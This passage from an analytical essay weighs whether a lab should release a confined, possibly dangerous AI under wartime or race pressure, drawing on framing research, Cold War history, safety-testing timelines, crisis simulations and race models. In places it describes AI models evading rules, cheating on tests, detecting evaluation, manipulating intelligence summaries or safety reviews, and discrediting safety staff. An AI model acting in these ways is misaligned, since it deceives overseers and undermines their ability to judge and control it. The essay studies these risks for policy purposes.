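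Starr's limit is a 0.01% chance of death per person per year. A 5% chance that an AI kills everyone is 500 times that, incurred all at once. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Starr had power stations in mind and a country that is losing a war has more to gain from taking a risk. But 5% is the estimate of the laboratory's optimist, and any nuclear regulator would reject a risk that high outright.

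Khlaaf and Myers West also doubt that AI gives armed forces much of an advantage. That was easier to believe in April 2025 than it is now, after AI models attacked Hugging Face. But their complaint about who sets the threshold doesn't depend on that doubt. Nobody outside the industry has decided how much danger is acceptable, and this matters more as AI becomes more capable.

People can also set rules aside when there is no enemy, because AI seems unlike anything before it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) calls this "AI exceptionalism" and gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Talk of "rogue" agents made security failures at OpenAI look like unpredictable machine behavior, when ordinary law on cybersecurity and product safety might have applied. The paper says that people do this routinely, but one incident is weak evidence for that claim. Still, a team that thinks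 existing rules were never meant for its AI will find them easier to drop in a war.

### Sure losses and gambles

Psychologists have found that people take more risks when they see a choice in terms of losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22%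 of this group chose the first programme.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further loss hurts less than the one before. If 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, the gamble looks better.

The result has held up well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was about half the original size, but it was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and no weaker outside the United States. By comparison, researchers who recently tried to repeat 274 findings from the social and behavioural sciences succeeded with 151 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports a survey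 of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect about as large as Klein's. In an earlier analysis of more than 40 similar experiments, 63% chose the sure option when the description was about gains and 41% when it was about losses, a difference of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original experiment.

Emergency language frames the choice as one between losses. "If we keep the AI confined, the capital falls" presents confinement as a sure loss and release as a gamble that might avoid it. Tversky and Kahneman found that certainty itself makes a loss seem worse. Most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to the certain loss of 75, although the gamble would lose 80 lives on average. When both probabilities were ten times smaller, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

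They also found that people can mistake a conditional loss for a certain one. In one version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a 10% probability. Respondents chose between the two programmes as though the virus certainly carried it. A general invites the same mistake by saying "If the enemy attacks in the spring, we will lose the capital" and going straight on to the options. Suppose the attack has a 10% probability and the AI would halve the danger. The threshold is then about 5%, but officials who forget the "if" will treat defeat as certain and accept a much higher risk.

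Students filling in a questionnaire are a poor model of a war cabinet, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university staff, and a related experiment with real money gave results like the hypothetical one. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues that found the effect with both real and invented diseases. The closest evidence on officials comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), in which Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected the politicians' choices about risk, and overall they were at least as prone to such errors as other people.

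So being an official probably doesn't protect someone from this effect. The size of the effect in a real emergency is much less clear, because officials have advisers and may have to answer for the outcome. In the disease problem, the worst result of gambling is 600 deaths, the same as doing nothing, whereas releasing an AI could kill far more people than the war would. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still gamble then.

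A committee might magnify the effect of wording. If nine people vote independently and each has a 63% chance of choosing the sure option, it wins about 79% of the time. If each has a 41% chance, it wins about 29% of the time. A change of wording that shifts individuals by 22 percentage points would therefore shift the committee by 50. Real committees discuss a choice before voting, which could help if someone restates it in the other form. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the effect disappeared. A briefing on release could do the same with almost no extra work, by giving both the expected survivors and the expected deaths for every option.

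### The lesser evil in climate policy

Climate researchers have argued for years about a proposal with a similar structure, which is that scientists should prepare the stratospheric geoengineering that Baum discusses. Supporters argue that if emissions stay high, the world may one day have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe, and that geoengineering is the less bad of the two.

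The philosopher Stephen Gardiner criticized this reasoning in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). Gardiner doesn't deny that geoengineering could be the lesser evil in some imaginable nightmare, but he objects that an argument starting from the nightmare leaves out a lot. The people now planning for the emergency would have largely caused it, and they could still cut emissions but prefer not to. They could also prepare in other ways, such as helping the countries that climate change would hit hardest. And someone who rightly chooses the lesser evil may still have done something terrible, for which they bear responsibility if they helped create the situation.

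A defender can reply that who is to blame doesn't change the options. If the catastrophe is coming, the people it threatens need whatever works, and most of them did nothing to cause it. I see no flaw in this argument when it is applied only to the final choice.

Gardiner's point is stronger earlier, when the people who might later plead necessity can still avoid that necessity. If a developer gives up on safety research to keep pace with rivals, and then says that only its untested AI can save the country, it has helped to remove the alternatives.

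*Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (2015), by Jana Sillmann and colleagues, raises the more practical objection that cooling the planet might not stop the emergencies people have in mind. An ice sheet that has begun to collapse may keep collapsing after temperatures fall. Scientists may also be unable to tell in time that a tipping point is near, and declaring an emergency is a political act as well as a scientific one. The danger may be real while *h*, the share of it that the remedy removes, is close to zero. Similarly, an AI that could have prevented a war might be of little use in the war's last three weeks.

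Joshua Horton, who viewed solar geoengineering more favourably, reached a similar conclusion in *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering* (2015). He argued that supporters should stop presenting it as a last resort and consider it as one possible way of managing climate risk. Critics may answer that this makes the technology easier to adopt, since nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. The same is true of releasing an AI in small steps during peacetime. But gradual use leaves time to compare the remedy with others and to stop if it goes wrong, while an emergency may not leave time for either.

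### The missile gap

Official estimates of a threat can be far too high. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, issued jointly by the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and other politicians accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" to open. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, at most a twentieth of the 500 missiles forecast for 1961 or 1962.

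Part of the error came from treating the 1958 figures for what Soviet industry could build as a forecast of what it would build. The Soviet leaders built much less. Several sources of evidence also stood to gain from high estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, since a weaker country benefits if its enemy thinks it is strong.

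Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap, because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed little sign of a large Soviet missile force. But the planes had covered only part of the country, and he kept the flights secret. The burden of proof had shifted to sceptics, who needed to show that there were no missiles in places nobody had photographed.

Officials also underestimate threats. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one that August. So a team can't correct for exaggeration by dividing every threat estimate by twenty, but it can work out how an error would change its decision. If officials put the chance of disaster at 60% and the AI would halve it, the threshold is 43%. If the true chance is 6%, the threshold is 3%. An AI with a 10% risk is well below the first threshold but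 above the second.

### Who supplies the evidence of the emergency

The laboratory would probably learn about the emergency from parties with a stake in whether the AI is released. A developer may gain money, influence or a government contract if officials believe that only its AI can help. An armed service may gain a weapon. The AI may gain its freedom, if it has aims that freedom would serve. Opponents of release, such as a general whose command the AI would replace or a company that sells a competing system, can also have interests.

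The people who know most about a threat usually have something to gain from being believed. Their claims may still be true, and excluding them would leave the team ignorant. A better safeguard is to have someone with nothing to gain check the claims, and to have different groups estimate the threat, the AI's usefulness and the AI's risk, so that one optimistic group can't supply all three estimates.

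Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars outside organisations and individuals who review its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The individuals also may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. These rules cover evidence about the danger from Anthropic's own models. Evidence that an outside danger makes a model necessary should be reviewed under the same rules, because an error in either kind of evidence can lead to the same release.

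In the policy, Anthropic also recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be good at deception, along with careful analysis of whether AI manipulation has made much of the key evidence suspect. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone, and it concerns threats from AI systems, not wars or pandemics. But an AI that sorts intelligence reports for a general staff could mislead the staff about a war without lying, just by putting the most alarming reports at the top.

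Even evidence the AI can't influence helps only if it would look different if the threat were smaller. American officials eventually got such evidence from the Corona satellites, which photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had. The first film came back in August 1960, almost three years after Sputnik.

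## What is lost when there is little time to decide

The laboratory with the confined AI has three weeks to decide, whereas American officials waited years for better evidence about the missile gap. With more time it would run more safety tests and let outsiders check them. Colleagues could raise objections, and somebody might think of another way to stop the enemy. The team might also discover that the danger was not real.

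On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighters took off in response. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. The officers could rule out an attack quickly because they had separate instruments that would have detected the missiles. By contrast, a report that a rival is about to switch on a secret AI might take months to check.

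The value of such a check can be calculated. Suppose the alarm has a one-in-three chance of being false, and the chance of disaster is 90% if it is real, or 60% overall. The AI would halve the danger but has a 20% risk of causing an equally bad disaster itself. That risk is well below the 43% threshold, so releasing the AI is better than never using it. Releasing it immediately leaves a 44% chance of disaster. If the team could first learn whether the alarm was false, and release the AI only if it was real, the chance would fall to 37%. The difference of about 7 percentage points is the AI's risk multiplied by the chance of a false alarm, because the check lets the team avoid that risk when the alarm is false. Waiting for the check is worthwhile if the delay adds less than about 7 points of danger.

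The three-week deadline is also just the general staff's estimate of when the capital will fall. If the capital would actually hold for ten weeks, the team will have given up seven weeks of testing unnecessarily.

### Months of testing cut to days

Companies have shortened safety tests even without a war. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023, while some newer models had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

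OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is a fair answer for tests that consist of thousands of questions, which software can run through overnight, but it is less convincing for testing in which a researcher notices something odd and needs two weeks to work out what it means.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected figures for outside testers from the companies' and testers' own documents:

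| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, on biological risks | Eight days |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one developer gave any outside group before a release was between two and three weeks. This figure understates total testing, since companies also test their own models, often for longer.

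Testers can also do less in the available time than its length suggests. Those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Large tests have become very expensive to run. The models also cheat more and increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

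Usage limits matter because testers can sometimes make up for a short deadline by running many copies of a model at once. Suppose an AI does something dangerous on average once every 200 days of operation. Ten copies have a 33% chance of showing the behaviour at least once in eight days, and a 95% chance in two months. Testers allowed to run 75 copies could reach 95% in eight days. But no number of copies will reveal the behaviour in eight days if it appears only after one copy has worked for a month and built up a long memory of its actions.

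Short tests just before a launch can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the cyberattack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from this, but its point about timing is right. The laboratory's AI is finished and has already got round a rule several times, and the most useful evidence of why may be in months of training records that nobody could read in three weeks.

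### Groups under threat

A deadline also changes how people use the time they have. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations tend to become rigid when something threatens them. They take in less information and rely more on what they already believe. Control moves towards the top, and people fall back on the response they have practised most. This can work well against a familiar threat, such as a fire in a building where everyone has done the drill, but it works badly when the threat is new and the practised response doesn't fit.

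The theory seems to conflict with the finding that people gamble when they see a choice in terms of losses. A rigid group should do what it usually does, so a laboratory that has kept its AI confined for years should keep it confined. But a general staff under attack habitually uses every weapon it has. If control moves to the top and a general is in charge, the habitual response may be to release the AI. Whether the theory predicts caution or recklessness therefore depends on who takes charge.

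Later experiments gave the theory partial support. In *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (1985), Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly had groups of business students run simulated companies for several days. Groups under threat used less information, as predicted, but did not concentrate control among fewer people. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991), an experiment with US Navy personnel, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found that people under stress, including those in the leading role, became more willing to take in information from their partners, which is close to the opposite of rigidity. In a 2011 Dutch experiment, Wim Kamphuis, Anthony Gaillard and Ad Vogelaar told some three-person teams that the oxygen in their room might be reduced while they worked. The leaders of those teams became more controlling, and the teams discussed less.

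The evidence that threatened groups narrow their attention is somewhat better than the evidence that they centralise control, but neither effect is certain. The groups studied were all small, and none of their members expected to lose their country. A real war cabinet might be more rigid because the stakes are higher, or less rigid because its members have been through crises before.

### Six days in October 1962

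The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a government using extra time to change its mind. On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a U-2 had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers and secretly taped many of their meetings, so historians don't have to rely only on memoirs. On the first day, Kennedy and most of the others expected to bomb the sites.

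Over the following days the air strike looked worse. The military could not promise to destroy every missile, and any that survived might be fired at American cities. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had raised the idea of a naval blockade on the first day, but it had little support then. A blockade would give the Soviet leaders a chance to back down, and Kennedy could still order an air strike later. By the weekend most of the group preferred it. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if the group had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they probably would not have chosen so prudently.

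He had more reason to be relieved than he knew. The Soviet Union had over 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. If the United States had followed an air strike with an invasion, its troops could have faced those weapons.

The Cuban missile crisis can't prove on its own that slower decisions are safer. Waiting was also dangerous, because Soviet crews kept working throughout and some of the missiles were ready to fire by the end. Nor did the extra days make everyone more cautious. When a missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba on 27 October, several advisers again pressed for an attack. The time was useful because the advisers spent it arguing. Kennedy also had months to consider the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and it was a disaster, partly because the people with doubts did not press them hard enough.

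The team with the AI could imitate part of this even in three weeks. The blockade was attractive because it did not rule out the air strike. Letting the AI control a few unarmed reconnaissance drones might be a similar first step, if the team could still take back control.

### What players do in simulated crises

No government has yet had to decide whether to release a dangerous AI in a war, so researchers have used role-playing games to study how people might handle an AI crisis. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the United States, China and large AI companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games run over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong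 reasons to compete. Players often made international agreements, but these were hard to keep intact, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, so they describe patterns and don't measure how often players neglected safety.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a larger series of games called "Day After AGI". In each two-hour game, players act as senior national security officials who hear about a crisis, discuss it, and then learn how it has developed. RAND's Girven says the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios by October 2025, and that the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total number of games in the hundreds.

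*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games about a race to AGI. Players first heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company believed it had already reached it and wanted government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

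The players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures to meet a deadline that depended partly on how they defined AGI. The same could happen in the laboratory, where "the capital falls in three weeks" might mean that the enemy reaches the suburbs or that the government surrenders.

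Another scenario shows how much a government can learn in a week. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. At the start, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and robots had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, and one game week later they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had already moved against China would have started a confrontation with the country whose help it now needed. Players also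 said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive action.

Officials in Europe had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three games, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per game. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks and relied on what its developer told them, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Restricting the model also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

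These games are good at revealing what people ask for and can't get. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers RAND's largest published set, ten games with 119 players about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning. The games are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do. Players know that nobody will die, the designers choose the crisis, and people who accept an invitation are probably more interested in AI than the average minister. None of these RAND scenarios centred on whether to free a confined AI, and they don't isolate the effect of time, since every group gets about two hours. A more informative experiment would give some groups two hours and others two weeks to decide whether to release the same AI, and compare how many did.

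### Showing that the decision-maker understands

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep standards up under time pressure. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They worry that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system. People now write safety cases in a hurry, sometimes with AI help, and the result can look coherent even when nobody has thought it through.

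Their method adds two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent and based on evidence, whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and whether it fits what people in other fields know. The second, the Personal Understanding Statement, comes from the person who decides. They must show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why they are making this decision instead of a different one. They should be able to explain each of these in their own words, trace the reasoning, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge weak points, and say how the case could be revised. Suggested tests include having them defend the case without help from an AI and checking whether they spot the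 fault in plausible but faulty AI output.

Under the method, decision-makers may defer to experts, since nobody understands every part of a complex system, but they must say where they defer and why. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A minister in the war would have to write something like "I don't know why this AI got round its rule in testing, and my decision depends on knowing." The minister must then find out why, find someone whose understanding they have good reason to trust, or treat not knowing as a reason not to decide.

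A team of four tried the method over twelve weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI to write its software. They could not make a sound case for the original plan. They added controls to the system and changed the decision from whether to deploy the AI to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone.

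A laboratory that started this process in the last three weeks of a war would not finish in time, since twelve weeks were not enough even for an imaginary company. If the safety case already existed, a minister could write a short statement in a day or two, and the question about alternatives would be worth asking even with only an afternoon to decide. The trial's most useful result was that the team found a better decision than the one it had been given, and people in a hurry are likely to miss such an alternative.

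A harder problem is what to do when the answer is "we don't understand it well enough". If a team is close to despair and considers the two disasters equally bad, the threshold is so high that this answer wouldn't change its decision. But if the AI could kill everyone and the war could not, the same answer should rule out release. The method would at least stop a minister from treating the optimist's 5% as established knowledge.

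Barrett and colleagues also warn that an AI inside an organisation could corrupt the review, for instance by making the case too complex to follow or manufacturing pressure to accept it. Sudden pressure might look suspicious in peacetime, but in a war everyone is already under pressure, so an AI could add more without anybody noticing.

### Deciding before the emergency

Much of this work can be done before a crisis begins. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency. In one scenario, a company's tests show that its new AI has dangerous capabilities, and the company doubts its own safeguards. It uses the AI for research anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. The AI wins over staff with useful discoveries, then helps its allies argue that the people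 who want more safety measures can't be trusted. Those people have lost their influence by the time the danger is clear.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that government inspectors work inside AI companies, that experts staff a hotline, and that officials regularly interview company employees. They also want written plans for particular scenarios, with triggers for starting each one, and regular drills to test the plans. Most of this is for responding to an AI that has become dangerous. A government that might want to use a dangerous AI also needs a plan covering who may declare the emergency, how much risk they may accept, and which limited step they must try first.

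Progress since then has been slow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents, which is useful but much narrower. Players in the Robot Insurgency games that spring thought the United States had neither thought through a response plan nor built the means to carry one out. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise that same spring. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately. A year later, the European officials in the games by Shamir and colleagues still had no agreed thresholds.

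Another approach is to fix the testing time in advance. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the law should forbid developers to use a powerful new model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after they register that exact version with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many AIs working together, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version against one specific incident, and a higher body would have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set period.

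The narrow exception is a good idea because it would stop a government from using one crisis to release every model it had. But it would depend on an auditor who could say no to a government that was losing a war. If the auditor had never seen the model before, they would mostly be guessing whether to approve or refuse the release.

Reviewers who already know a system could give an informed opinion much faster. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo and METR, for a first round of work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. That gap would matter in an emergency, because an assessor who has seen a model's training and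 past failures might need only a day to judge a new use of it, whereas one who has seen only the finished model would have to start from scratch.

Plans can create deadlines of their own. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly hoped to avoid a war with France and asked for the German army to go east against Russia instead. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. His only detailed plan was for an attack in the west. A plan for releasing an AI should therefore include ways to stop and at least one detailed alternative to release. Otherwise, tired officials may release the AI because they have no other plan.

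A year earlier, the laboratory in the war could have run long tests to try to resolve its members' disagreement about the AI's risk. Nobody had to resolve it then, because they all wanted to keep the AI confined.

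## When the threat is a rival's AI

A rival developer might work faster because a laboratory is thinking of releasing its AI, whereas an enemy army doesn't march faster for that reason. Suppose the laboratory's country is at peace, and its staff fear that a less careful competitor will switch on a powerful system first. If they release their own AI to get ahead, the competitor will then be the one facing a rival's powerful system, and will have the same reason to hurry.

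Suppose two developers each put the risk from their own AI at 10% and the risk from the other's at 40%, because each trusts its own engineers more. Each also believes that releasing its AI first would halve the danger from the other's. By the formula used for the war, a developer that is certain the other will release has a threshold of 25%, which is above the 10% risk it sees in its own AI, so it releases too. If it is certain the other will hold back, its threshold is zero, because there is no threat to remove. It switches to releasing when it thinks the chance of the other's release is above about 45%. Both developers could therefore keep their AIs confined for years and then release them within days of each other because a rumour raised their estimates of that chance, even though neither AI had changed.

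If two rivals each believe their own AI is safer, at least one of them must be wrong. If each AI really has an independent 25% chance of causing a disaster, and neither protects anyone against the other, the chance of at least one disaster is about 44%.

### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called this kind of dilemma the AI deployment problem. A developer could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious might cause one instead. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) considers an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to build world-changing AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The scenario also includes an international agency that tracks such projects and presses governments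 to stop the dangerous ones.

Magma's first tasks are to make its AI safer and to guard it, since a thief who copied the model's weights could release it with little further work. It also tries to make deals with competitors, such as merging or owning shares in each other, so that whoever comes second doesn't lose everything. It shares information selectively, because a reckless company that is warned about what the AI can do may also learn how to build one.

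Once Magma has systems that it can reasonably trust, it deploys them to reduce the danger from other developers' systems. If that isn't enough, the agency may ask governments to suppress dangerous projects, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. (A pivotal act, a single action that stops all rivals, would go further still.) If others are still about to release something worse, Karnofsky considers releasing an AI that might be catastrophically misaligned, but only as "a true last resort". He wants a high bar for this because any developer will tend to think the world is better off if it acts first.

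For each of the two developers above, the case for release depends entirely on its belief that its own AI is safer. If either assumed that both AIs carried the same 25% risk, its threshold would be 14% even if it were certain that the other would release, so it should keep its own AI confined. Because the belief may come from that bias, a developer that can't persuade informed outsiders of it probably shouldn't act on it.

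Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are competent and well-meaning and trust each other, which he admits is a relatively rosy setup. Critch and Krueger (2020) warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that even teams that fully understand the danger may take resources away from safety to beat a competitor. A military or terrorist group might go further and deploy its AI in a "desperate attempt" to overthrow its competitors by force.

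### Skill, safety and the winner of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how much safety competing teams would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

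A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take the case in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut only adds to the danger, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

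*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
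|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so can information about skill. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking fewer precautions than the others. If every team knows everyone's skill, the strongest always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in skill and *e* is the level of enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

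Adding teams sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

The finding about information applies only to what teams know about capabilities. It isn't an argument against the outside testing and published evidence that would help a team judge how dangerous its AI is, because every team in the model already knows exactly how safe its AI is. Real developers don't know this, and one that believed its safety level was 0.9 when it was really 0.6 would be four times as dangerous as it thought. The model also doesn't let teams negotiate once the race starts. Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing the race by building trust,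 merging teams or agreeing on common aims.

### How people behave when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

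The researchers predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would behave more safely than players facing 60%, and that cautious people would choose the safe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. In the fullest statistical model, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe development by more than 80%.

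The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did choose the unsafe option more often, but race position on its own had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest models, and barely so. The researchers looked for both patterns after their predictions failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a disastrous AI could kill people on both sides. Still, copying a rival's unsafe choice is what the two developers at the start of this section would do.

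### When one mistake is enough

Even when all developers want the best for the world, one of them can release an AI that almost all of them consider too dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. For example, five developers might have similar AIs, and releasing one would do more harm than good. If each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases its AI.

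If each of *N* developers makes the mistake with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With 20 developers instead of five, the chance would be 88%. The most optimistic developer decides the outcome, just as the most optimistic bidder at an auction wins and often pays too much.

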